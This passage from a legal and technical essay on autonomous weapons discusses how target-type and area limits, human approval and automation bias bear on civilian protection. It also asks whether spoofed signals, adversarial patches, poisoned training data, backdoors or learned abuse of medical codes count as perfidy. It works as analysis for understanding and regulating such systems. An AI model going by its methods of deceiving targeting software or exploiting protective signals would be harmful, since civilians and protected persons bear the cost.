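| Military radar | Pulses in a known pattern | Copying the pulses, or switching the radar off | Very likely, if no civil radar uses that pattern |
| Tank | Outline and heat | Inflating a dummy, or covering a real tank | Likely, unless it is a wreck or a monument |
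| Bus or truck | Outline | Putting soldiers inside | Very little |
| Propane tank | Outline | Painting or covering it | Almost nothing |
| Person | Clothing, weapon, posture | Changing clothes, hiding the weapon, feigning surrender | Nothing |

A ballistic missile is easy to recognise by its speed, which also makes it dangerous. If an enemy slowed one down until it moved like an airliner, the defenders could shoot it down easily. An enemy can still use decoys above the atmosphere, where no air slows them and light objects released by a missile follow the same path as the warhead. An interceptor that hits a decoy is wasted, but the mistake probably kills nobody. It is worse to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and Patriot's software did this twice in 2003 without any deception by an enemy.

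Radars and tanks are also good targets by this measure, but they are easier to imitate. The harm a decoy causes depends on where the enemy puts it. A transmitter that copies a radar's pulses draws a missile into an empty field if it is placed there, or into people's homes if it is on the roof of an apartment block. The rule "attack only military radars" doesn't prevent this, because the software identifies the transmitter as a military radar.

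Tanks can also stop being military objectives while still looking the same. Many towns in eastern Europe display old Soviet tanks on plinths, and children climb on them. If a weapon correctly classified one as a tank and attacked it, the person who chose the target profile would have made the mistake of assuming that an army was using every tank in the area.

That assumption is much weaker for a bus. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily, then returns to carrying only civilians before the strike. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are significantly less likely to hit a protected object if their users restrict them to things that are military by nature. This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measured error rates, but the reasoning is convincing because a bus, unlike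 a missile, can change status depending on whom it carries. The ICRC wants a treaty to include the restriction, although the latest UN draft left it out.

People are the hardest class of target. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. This judgement covers wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians.

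If an army allows its autonomous weapons to attack only tanks, a fighter gains nothing against them by dressing as a farmer, putting on a white coat or pretending to surrender, because they would not attack him even if he fought in uniform. But the weapons will also spare many fighters who are lawful targets, and the army accepts these false protected errors in advance. Its enemy can respond by moving troops in vans, and the army then has to stop them with weapons that people aim.

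The restriction doesn't fully protect people who surrender. A tank crew that has turned the gun away and is climbing out is hors de combat, but the tank still matches the target profile.

Lawyers also disagree about how narrow the choice of target has to be. An attacker must direct each attack at a "specific military objective". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2023), reports that some read this phrase as allowing a whole class of targets, which others dispute. Under the broader reading, a commander may launch a weapon at "enemy tanks in this valley". Otherwise, the commander needs some reason to think that particular tanks are there.

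### Clearing an area

The other way to avoid having to identify people is to make sure that only enemies are present. A military can fence off a minefield, warn residents to leave a strip of front line, or patrol waters far from shipping lanes. Militaries already use most of their autonomous weapons in places like these, and the ICRC notes that many of the weapons are fixed in one spot.

In a cleared zone, the weapon still has to detect something, but it doesn't have to work out whose side that thing is on, because the commander has already assumed that anything moving there is hostile. Disguise therefore doesn't work. The weapon ignores all signs of identity, genuine or false, so it kills a real doctor looking for the wounded as well as a fighter in a doctor's coat.

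Civilians who ignore a warning to leave, or who can't leave, keep their legal protection. The assumption is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the zone is empty. Checking this is easier than identifying people, because an observer only has to find them, but they may be in cellars, under trees or asleep indoors.

Even if the zone was empty at the start, the evidence goes out of date. Suppose that civilians wander in at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability that at least one has entered after t hours is

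$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

With one arrival every ten hours on average, λ is 0.1 per hour. The probability of at least one arrival is about 5% after half an hour, 10% after one hour, 45% after six hours and 91% after a day. If people are equally likely to turn up in any square kilometre, enlarging the zone has the same effect as extending the time, so a zone six times as large reaches 45% in the first hour.

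Real arrivals are worse than this because they aren't random. Families travel together, and people who have stayed put for months may all run when shells start landing in the next village. So the zone is most likely to fill with civilians when the fighting is heaviest, which is also when an army would most want to use it.

How long the assumption has to hold depends on the weapon. A ship's close-in gun, which shoots at missiles in their last few kilometres of flight, needs the sky ahead to be free of friendly aircraft for several seconds. A loitering munition needs its search area to stay clear for perhaps an hour. For a landmine, the assumption has to hold until someone removes the mine or it stops working, which may be decades after the war ends. A commander can therefore improve identification by shortening the mission, without changing the sensors. The ICRC asks commanders to account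 for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, which is manageable over seconds but nearly impossible over weeks.

An enemy can undermine a limit on where a weapon operates in at least two ways. It can send civilians into the zone, for instance by telling refugees that a road there is safe. This is unlawful, but the side using the weapon still has a duty to spare them. The enemy can also jam or counterfeit the satellite signals that many weapons use to calculate their position. If false signals shifted a munition's estimated position by three kilometres, it could search an inhabited village under rules that its commander wrote for an empty field.

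A weapon can avoid this by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a Russian drone called the V2U navigates this way despite jamming. An enemy would have to alter the landscape to mislead such a weapon, though snow or heavy shelling can also alter it without any intent to deceive.

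A cleared zone also doesn't help a weapon distinguish soldiers who are still fighting from those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. At best, it separates soldiers from civilians, and a wounded soldier lying in the zone is still where the commander expected an enemy to be.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* summarises the interview. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode", searched for targets and attacked them. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. People later flew other drones over the area to see what had happened, and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

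AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy's description of the method: "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". By that description, the drones needed software to find people and vehicles but relied on the choice of area to tell enemies from everyone else.

If the drones really did attack everything they saw, a Russian soldier would have gained nothing by putting on a farmer's coat or raising his hands to surrender. The later flights could not have revealed a surrender either, because a body doesn't show what the person was doing a minute before the explosion. Whether any civilians were at risk depends on how well somebody had checked the area and how long before the launch. Some residents have stayed in front-line towns through months of shelling in this war, so a place on the front can't be assumed to be empty.

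The only evidence that the test happened comes from one man whose company makes the drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially fields no such weapons. The article adds that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it very hard to check afterwards whether an attack was lawful.

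Tom's Hardware adds that Ukraine bans its drones from targeting people autonomously in the final stage of an attack, though officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. One academic took the episode as a sign that keeping people in control works better militarily. That may be right, but the ban would explain just as well why there was no second test, and ten drones are too few to judge by.

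### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has more physical evidence, and the choice of target was much worse. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

The public account comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, which relied mainly on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. As The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) retells it, Russian operators directed the drone to a gas station, where its software was to choose the exact target. Its makers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. Before reaching the tanks, the drone failed to steer around a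 building and exploded nearby. DroneXL reports that it hit the wall of an apartment building, close to a group of people sheltering.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists what investigators found in the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city:

- There were video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.
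- There were Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.
- The data were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said that they could see stored images of the terrain, and that the code showed which kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack.

The target-recognition code matters most among these findings, because the missing antenna and the Jetson module have other possible explanations. DroneXL acknowledges that a drone with no antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates. Such a drone could still use a Jetson, despite DroneXL's argument that it would have no use for one, because the V2U uses the same module to navigate by terrain. The public has to rely on Ukrainian investigators, who work for one side in the war, for what the code contains. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own,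 but could not confirm what software they had been running.

It is also unclear how much of this came from the drone that killed people. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that were largely intact, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of the same investigation, the Ukrainians analysed chips from drones that had not exploded. DroneXL and Meduza can be read as saying that the Ukrainians also extracted data from the module of the drone used in the 6 July strike. If they did not, the claim about that drone's software is an inference from drones of the same model in the same series of attacks, which is reasonable but weaker than reading the code itself.

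Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called this the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. If the account is right, they died because the drone couldn't get past a building. Nobody has shown that the drone mistook them for something else, or that anyone had spoofed it. It may not have selected a target before it hit the wall.

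The case does show that limiting the type of target achieves little when the type has no connection with military use. Even if the drone had flown perfectly and recognised every propane tank, it would have blown up the tanks at a filling station in a city of civilians. Fuel can be a military objective, for example at a depot that supplies an armoured brigade, but the depot's tanks can look identical to a filling station's, so somebody has to know who gets the fuel, which a camera can't see.

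DroneXL reports that the tests in Zaporizhzhia concentrated on gas pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. A recruitment office is more plausibly a military objective than a gas pump, but from the air it looks like any other office building. Local air-defence officials said they did not know why Russia had chosen these objects. One possible reason is that pumps and tanks have standard shapes and stay in the same place, which makes them convenient for training software whether or not they are lawful to attack.

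Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the three people who died, but the operators had also picked a particular gas station. The city's acting mayor said Russian drones hit its gas stations 54 times in 24 days that July, so this strike looks like part of a campaign that people had ordered rather than an arbitrary result of the software.

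The place limit covered only a filling station, but no one had reason to think the station was empty. The people who died were also outside it, on the approach. For a zone to protect civilians, an army has to account for the drone's route and everywhere the drone might come down if something goes wrong.

The Bakhmut drones relied on a limit on area. Everything in the area was supposed to be hostile, so the software hardly needed to discriminate. In Zaporizhzhia, the Molniya relied instead on a limit on target type, and its software was supposed to distinguish a particular type of tank in an area full of protected people. The two limits protect civilians best in combination, as when a weapon attacks only warships and only in waters without merchant traffic. An enemy then has to produce a convincing false warship and also get civilians into the area, and a mistake about either the target or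 the area need not be fatal.

### What a second look can catch

Neither the quadcopters nor the Molniya had a radio link, so nobody could have called off their attacks. The obvious remedy is to keep the link and have a person approve each target. In the simplest version, the software draws a box around an object, labels it and shows the picture to an operator, who has a few seconds to approve or reject the target.

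A human check should stop many adversarial examples, such as the turtle that software mistook for a rifle. People and neural networks tend to be fooled by different things, so the check is useful even though both see the same image.

A human check helps far less against deceptions designed to fool people than against those designed to fool software. A good inflatable tank or a fighter in a white coat can mislead the operator as well as the software.

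People also struggle to detect AI-generated fakes. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people. The listeners spotted the fakes 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped them only slightly. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid had volunteers sort images of faces into real and artificial. The volunteers were right 48% of the time, no better than chance, and a second group given training and feedback reached 59%. Both experiments used generators that are now several years old, so people would probably do worse against current fakes. The participants also knew to look for fakes, and an operator in battle may not.

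Reviewers may not use even the evidence they can see, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured this bias in students who flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, the students using it followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and they had been told that the gauges were always correct.

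An army could truthfully say that a human approved every strike even if the reviewer missed most of the errors. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of which are civilian vehicles. A reviewer who caught 90% of the errors would approve 2 of those vehicles, while one who accepted wrong proposals as often as those students did would approve 13.

Training and high stakes may not prevent these errors. Related work by Mosier and Skitka found the same kinds of error among professional airline pilots, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had a great deal at stake, unlike the students. The bias also varies with experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from an AI or a human. The people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied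 on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that training could help, but that a short course might be worse than none.

More accurate software makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because people miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An operator who has approved 200 correct targets in a row is in much the same position when the software then mistakes a school bus for a target.

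Confirmation also reduces only one type of error, false hostiles, because the operator can refuse only the targets that the software has flagged. A tank that the software has missed under a tarpaulin never appears on the operator's screen, so the check can't correct false protected errors. It adds to them whenever a cautious operator rejects a real target.

An army can make the human check more useful by giving the person information the software didn't have, such as a view from another angle, a report from a unit that knows the road, or ten more minutes of watching. The operator can also record a judgement before seeing the software's label, so that the label can't influence it. To help operators catch rare errors, commanders can add known false targets to the stream and see whether operators reject them, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners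 alert.

The Ukrainian pilots who accepted surrenders had the best conditions because they could signal to the soldier, watch the response and break off at the last moment. An operator who just presses an "approve" button thirty seconds before impact can do none of this. If a soldier raises his hands after the button is pressed, the approval is out of date, just as an old target profile would be.

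All of these improvements take time and a working link. A crew defending a ship has only seconds, so it has to rely almost entirely on the limits on target type and area. On a jammed front line there may be no link, so the army has to decide beforehand what a drone should do when it loses contact. If the drone gives up the attack, the enemy can protect its tanks with a jammer. If it carries on alone, the jamming has removed the human check, and civilians living nearby may be most at risk.

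## When deceiving a weapon is perfidy, and who answers for the result

The law of war allows most deceptions that do not exploit protected status. The best-known prohibition, on perfidy, is narrow and dates from 1977, when the target of a deception was normally a person.

### Perfidy element by element

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary "by resort to perfidy". A soldier who puts up his hands, waits for an enemy patrol to approach and then shoots one of its members breaks this rule. His act has all four elements:

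1. Inviting confidence. He does something to win the patrol's trust. Benefiting from an enemy's carelessness is not enough.
2. Protected status. The trust concerns protection under the law of war. Here the patrol believes that it must spare him. It would also count if he made the patrol believe that it was safe itself, for example under a flag of truce.
3. Intent to betray. He plans to shoot when he raises his hands. If he really meant to surrender but panicked and grabbed a rifle, he would lose his protection without committing perfidy.
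4. Result. The deception leads to someone's death, injury or capture.

Article 37 defines perfidy by the first three elements but prohibits it only when the fourth follows. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015) point out in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* that the prohibition doesn't cover a deception that destroys only a building or a car. So a soldier who raises his hands to an unmanned drone and then shoots it down does not violate the article, although he makes later surrenders harder to believe.

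Some states apply an even narrower rule. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which bind many states outside the Protocol, prohibit "treacherously" killing or wounding an enemy but not capturing one, and the United States does not accept that perfidy covers capture. In 2008 Colombia used a white helicopter and a cover story about a humanitarian organisation to recover hostages from the FARC, a rebel army, and captured some of its leaders in the process. Protocol I doesn't apply to civil wars, and Henderson and colleagues consider it unclear whether customary law prohibits capture by perfidy in them.

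An attack can be perfidy even if the person it harms is not the person it deceived. *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (Price, 2020) takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by international experts of how the law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender at a certain place, then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept it. This is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email, because it deceived whoever sent them there.

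Causation is harder to judge in the raid on the Ibn Sina hospital, where Israeli forces disguised as medics and civilians killed three men. The unit was clearly feigning protected status, but Article 37 requires that the deception invite an adversary's confidence, and the disguise may have worked mainly on hospital staff. A prosecutor would have to show that it also stopped the three men or someone on their side from resisting or escaping. A disguise chosen to get close to a target probably does invite the target's confidence, but the outcome would depend on facts that the public record doesn't settle.

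### Ruses, uniforms and emblems

Article 37 also lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. They mislead the enemy about where a force is or what it will do, but not about whom the law protects.

Two further articles prohibit misusing particular signs, even if the deception harms nobody. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross, the flag of truce and the other protective signs and signals in the treaties. Soldiers break this rule as soon as they set off in an ammunition truck displaying a red cross. Article 39 bans any use of neutral states' uniforms and flags in a conflict, and bans using the enemy's uniforms during attacks or to shield or assist military operations. Wearing an enemy uniform isn't perfidy, though, because being on the enemy's side is not a protected status.

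The table applies these rules to six fakes.

| Fake | If it harms nobody | If it leads to an enemy soldier's death |
|---|---|---|
| Inflatable tank | Lawful ruse | Lawful ruse |
| Coat that hides a soldier from a thermal camera | Lawful camouflage | Lawful camouflage |
| False friendly IFF reply | Probably a lawful ruse | Probably a lawful ruse |
| Hands raised to a drone in a feigned surrender | No breach of Article 37 | Perfidy if a person believed it, disputed if only software did |
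| False medical transponder code | Breach of Article 38 | Also perfidy if a person believed it, disputed if only software did |
| Patch that makes an army truck read as an ambulance to software | Probably no breach | Disputed |

A false reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) system signals that the sender is on the receiver's side. That is not a claim to legal protection, even though it can get an attacker close enough to kill many people. Price notes that the law allows soldiers to use enemy codes and passwords because armies are expected to guard them, and a coded IFF reply fits this description closely. Flags and uniforms get more protection because they don't work if an army keeps them secret or constantly changes them.

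An army truck that looks like a delivery van is a harder case. Henderson and colleagues explain that no rule requires armies to mark their land vehicles, so soldiers may travel in a plain van. The law is less clear on whether they may attack from one that looks civilian. In 2008 a bomb hidden in an apparently civilian vehicle killed Imad Mughniyah, a Hezbollah commander, in Damascus. Lawyers were still arguing in 2015 over whether disguising a weapon as a civilian object is perfidy. A courier company's logo on an army van would strengthen the case that its crew was feigning civilian status.

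The rules differ again at sea. A warship may fly a false flag, even a neutral one, as long as it raises its own before opening fire. It may not pose as a hospital ship or as a passenger ship carrying civilians. By analogy, a warship could probably broadcast a cargo ship's name over the Automatic Identification System (AIS) while it approached, but would have to reveal its identity before attacking. It is unclear how it should do that when the target is beyond the horizon and can't see a flag.

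### The case for requiring a human victim of the deception

Article 37 describes acts that invite an adversary's confidence "to lead him to believe" something. If a false signal causes a weapon's software to hold fire and no person sees the signal, it is debatable whether anyone was led to believe something.

The *Tallinn Manual* experts considered a hypothetical attack on a pacemaker, an implanted device that regulates the heart. In Price's version, an enemy sends malware to the pacemakers of military officials. The devices accept it as an update from their civilian manufacturer, then malfunction and kill the wearers. Most of the experts thought such an attack would violate the rule against perfidy. A minority disagreed because "confidence presupposes human involvement", and Price argues the minority was right.

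He first argues from the wording of Article 37, which prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary. Nobody can kill or injure a computer, so the adversary must be a person. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime is more explicit, since it requires the perpetrator to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". American law has a similar requirement.

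Price also argues that a court could not look for confidence in a machine. The pacemaker accepts the malware because the malware meets conditions in its program. A designer could make the pacemaker's log read "accepted because of civilian status", but the device would still work the same way.

Finally, he argues that the rule exists to preserve trust between people, so that enemies can still negotiate, surrender and spare civilians. Armies should protect their own computers, just as they protect their passwords.

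Velenczei, in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), likewise concludes that AI lacks the belief and trust that perfidy presupposes, though she worries about the gap this leaves in the law. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), also favors the view that machines merely execute their programming and cannot be fooled.

The strict reading fits the text well but makes an odd distinction. Price considers three versions of the pacemaker attack, all of which kill the victim in the same way. The attack is perfidy if the owner has to approve the false update on a phone, but not if the device installs the malware automatically. It is also not perfidy if the malware first switches the phone's settings to automatic approval, because the owner then has no chance to be deceived. Price admits that the distinction can seem arbitrary, but argues that the rule punishes unlawful deception,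 not the killing of officials who were lawful targets anyway.

This line would weaken the law as armies automated more. Using a fake ambulance to persuade an operator to cancel a strike could be perfidy, but using it to make an autonomous weapon's software cancel the strike would not be.

The comparison with passwords is also weaker here than in cyberspace, because the enemy must be able to read a medical signal. Price's own explanation of why emblems deserve more protection than codes therefore applies to emblems that machines read. He would instead extend the rules on emblems to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine.

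### The functional reading

*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which Kwik and Velenczei wrote with Samuel White for the Lieber Institute, reaches the opposite conclusion from the pair's earlier work. It begins with a hypothetical convoy on a contested road at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian transponder codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. A surveillance system classifies them as medical and recommends holding fire, and the system that controls the weapons accepts the recommendation. Minutes later the vehicles, which have no one on board, launch loitering munitions and kill some of the defenders.

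White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that deceiving an autonomous weapon can be perfidy. In their view, a system relies on a signal, even if it has no beliefs, when the signal causes it to act as the law would require towards a protected person or object. For there to be perfidy, someone must deliberately fake a sign of protected status to deceive the enemy's system, the system must hold back because of it, and the deceiver must exploit that restraint to harm people. Only the intent of the people who designed or directed the deception matters, so nobody has to prove that a machine had intentions.

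The main argument for this reading is that the rule protects the signals themselves. A false medical code makes armies less willing to respect real ones, whether it deceives a person or a program.

The two readings differ less in the convoy case than they appear to. Under either one, the false transponder codes would normally breach Article 38 before the convoy fired a shot. If an officer saw the label "medical convoy" on a screen and decided not to intervene, the codes also deceived a person, and even Price could call it perfidy. The readings differ most when no person sees the cue and no emblem or official signal is involved, as when a soldier feigns surrender to an autonomous weapon and then attacks the troops it was guarding.

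For that case, the functional reading is a more convincing account of what states should do, because it gives real surrenders the same protection before a machine as before a person. It is a weaker basis for convicting someone, because criminal courts usually read offences narrowly and the International Criminal Court's definition mentions persons. A state could therefore be responsible for a breach of Article 37 even if the soldier who carried it out is not convicted of perfidy.

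### The compliance paradox

The Lieber Institute article gives a practical reason, which it calls the compliance paradox, for closing the gap. The more reliably a weapon holds fire when it detects a protective sign, the more an enemy can gain by faking one. If the law allowed such faking, armies would have an incentive to make their weapons ignore protective signs.

Human soldiers can fall for the same tricks, but their reactions are less predictable. A tired crew might stop the convoy, ask for papers or open fire by mistake. If software always holds its fire for a certain code, an enemy can test the trick once, then plan around it and copy it across a whole fleet of vehicles. This kind of deception doesn't depend on pity or panic, so a machine's lack of emotion doesn't protect against it.

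Calling the trick perfidy would make it illegal but remove only part of the incentive to use it. An enemy willing to break the law could still do it, and the army it targets would still have a reason to distrust medical codes. The law can discourage the trick mainly through later prosecutions and lost support from other states. Those are weak deterrents when investigators can't show who programmed the convoy or why.

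Designers can weaken the paradox without ignoring the signs, because a system that must not attack something may still watch it. In the scenario, the defenders were unprepared because their systems treated "medical" as "harmless". A better system would hold its fire while tracking the convoy, warn nearby troops and reassess the threat as soon as a launcher opened. The Protocol similarly allows an opposing force to order medical aircraft to land for inspection in some circumstances. However, these measures take time and space, which are limited when a convoy stops 200 metres from a command post.

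### Signals no human would recognise

Both readings are harder to apply to fakes that mean nothing to a person. White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a transmitter that sends a signal that sounds like random noise but that the enemy's software classifies as a medical convoy. A printed patch could similarly make a camera's software label an army truck an ambulance.

On the strict reading, a deception that only software perceives is not perfidy. Article 38 probably doesn't prohibit it either, because the noise is not a recognised medical signal and the patch is not a red cross. The least attractive result of the strict reading is that a deceiver could lawfully fool a weapon designed to spare ambulances, as long as the fake looked nothing like an ambulance to people. Price's proposed extension of the emblem rules would cover a pattern designed to look like a red cross to a machine, but might not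 cover one that made the machine apply the label "ambulance" in some other way.

The functional reading would treat the noise or patch as perfidy if somebody engineered it to produce a protected label and then took advantage of that label to kill. This reading must also separate such a patch from ordinary camouflage, since both stop the weapon from firing. Kwik's earlier article helps by distinguishing a deceiver who wants a particular protected label from one who only wants to avoid the label "soldier". The second deceiver may never learn what label the software assigned instead.

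The distinction between feigning protected status and camouflage corresponds to the technical one between targeted and untargeted attacks on image recognition. An engineer who searches for a pattern that maximises the score for "ambulance" is feigning protected status. One who searches for any pattern that stops the software from recognising a truck is making camouflage, even if the software then mislabels the truck as an ambulance. Investigators may be unable to tell from the pattern alone which the engineer was trying to do, and would need the engineer's code, test records or messages.

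Intent can also change after the design is finished. Suppose an army tests fifty patterns on a captured drone and keeps one because the drone ignores it. Using the pattern is camouflage at first. If the army later learns that the pattern works by imitating an ambulance and uses it to get close enough to attack, it is knowingly exploiting a protected status.

Software might also discover such a trick without anyone asking for it, as Kwik and a co-author suggest in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). A system that learns by trial and error which signals get its vehicles past enemy weapons could settle on a medical code because it works. White, Kwik and Velenczei exclude this case from their definition because nobody intended the deception. A state that did intend it could therefore claim that its software learned the trick on its own.

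Another problem is that the functional reading can make a deception's legality depend on how the victim's software works. One weapon may sort vehicles into "tank", "truck" and "ambulance", while another detects only tanks. A patch that makes a tank unrecognisable to the second weapon can't exploit the protection given to ambulances, because that weapon has no ambulance category. The same patch might make the first weapon classify the tank as an ambulance. The deceiver usually can't inspect either weapon's software, so a fair rule has to judge what the deceiver intended and knew, not which label the software produced.

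### Who answers when a deceived weapon hits civilians

The fakes discussed so far make a weapon hold its fire. An enemy can also cause a false hostile error, making the weapon attack a bus or a market. Article 37 largely doesn't apply to this, because the deception doesn't invite trust in anyone's protected status. The main legal question is which side is carrying out the attack, since the attacker has to verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions.

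Traditionally, the side that fired is responsible for the result. A bomb that misses because of misdirection is still part of the attack by the force that dropped it. During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that Britain aimed to draw the bombs away from their real targets, not to destroy English homes.

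This answer is less satisfactory the more the deceiver controls the outcome. A hacker who takes over an armed drone and flies it into a school is clearly the attacker. Patches and tampered training data fall in between, because the deceiver influences the weapon's choice without controlling it. Kwik fears that each side could then call the other the attacker, and that neither would take the precautions required of an attacker.

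Kwik therefore proposes a test based on foreseeable harm. The deceiver takes on an attacker's duties if the deception is meant to cause violence or if violent results are reasonably foreseeable. The outcome depends largely on what the deceiver wants the weapon to do:

| Aim of the deception | Example | Does the deceiver become an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the weapon hit its own side | Software reads the user's tanks as enemy tanks | Yes |
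| Make it hit civilians | Patterned bags, handed out at a market, read as rifles | Yes |
| Make it waste shots on anything | Software sees tanks that aren't there | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it less accurate in any way | Interference causes random errors | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make it hold fire | Sunglasses make soldiers read as civilians | Normally no |

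The middle cases matter most in practice. A deceiver who makes a weapon detect tanks that aren't there may not care whether it shoots at trees or houses. Harm to civilians would be hard to foresee in an empty desert but obvious in a town, where the deceiver would have the same duties as any attacker, including calling off the deception if the expected civilian harm was excessive.

This goes further than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts. According to Kwik, the manual shifts responsibility to a hacker who intends indiscriminate strikes, but not to one who merely foresees them. Kwik wants to include foreseeable strikes because the weapon's user often can't detect the deception before the weapon fires. In those cases, nobody will take precautions against it unless the deceiver has to.

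Timing affects what a deceiver can foresee. Poisoning means tampering with the data used to train a model, perhaps months before anyone deploys the weapon. The deceiver may not know where the weapon will be used or who will be nearby, so Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor is a hidden response that the deceiver trains into the model and later sets off with a trigger, such as a symbol on a wall. A backdoor is the most likely to count, since the deceiver chooses the moment and can see who is in the street.

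A deceiver who isn't attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians, as in every military operation, and Article 58 requires each side to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. Kwik concludes that nobody may use a deception that will obviously make a weapon rampage through a crowded street. The large exception is that a deceiver who isn't attacking doesn't have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

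Kwik's test has a gap when the victims are the deceiver's own civilians. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, considers a state that hacks an incoming missile. Redirecting the missile into an enemy neighbourhood is a new attack, but knowingly redirecting it onto the state's own people is not, because Article 49 defines an attack as violence "against the adversary". The state could still be violating its people's right to life under human rights law, and putting them at risk may also breach Article 58.

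Armies usually place decoys on land they hold. If a commander leaves a dummy artillery piece beside a farmhouse, hoping the enemy will kill the family and take the blame, that is much worse than an ordinary ruse. On CCDCOE's reading, though, it would not be an attack if the family were under the control of the commander's own side. The duties under Article 58 and human rights law fit the case better, but they are less precise than the rules on attacks.

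### What the weapon's user still owes

The user still has a duty to spare civilians when the enemy breaks the law. Article 51(8) sets this rule for breaches of Article 51, such as using civilians as shields, and Kwik applies the same principle to deceptions that unlawfully endanger civilians. After an ambush by a false medical convoy, an army may attack the vehicles that fired, but it may not set its weapons to attack every vehicle with a medical code, because the next one may be carrying patients.

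The user must also keep checking that the weapon works. If a guard turret at a market starts shooting at people with patterned bags, its operators have to stop it, even if the enemy handed out the bags and counts as the attacker. Sending it back to the market the next morning without finding the cause would be a new failure, and the danger would now be easy to foresee.

CCDCOE argues that the duty to take feasible precautions could also include securing a weapon against hacking, but acknowledges that states have not yet expressly accepted this obligation. No army could make a weapon impossible to deceive, and Kwik limits the user's responsibility to countermeasures that the user could foresee and identify. Under that limit, the user would be responsible if the weapon were deceived by a known type of patch that the developers never tested against, but might not be if the cause were a well-hidden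 backdoor that survived a careful legal and technical review.

Both sides can therefore be responsible for the same deaths, the deceiver for causing the strike and the user for ignoring a danger it should have noticed. It is also possible that neither is. Suppose an enemy plants mislabelled pictures in a public dataset, and a year later a weapon trained on them kills a family in a town the enemy had never heard of. Under Kwik's test, the enemy probably didn't launch an attack, though it may have breached its duty of constant care. If the developers examined the data thoroughly and found nothing wrong, the weapon's user may not have broken any rule. The user would have a much weaker defence if the developers had downloaded the pictures without checking them.

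## What accuracy the law demands and whether machines can meet it

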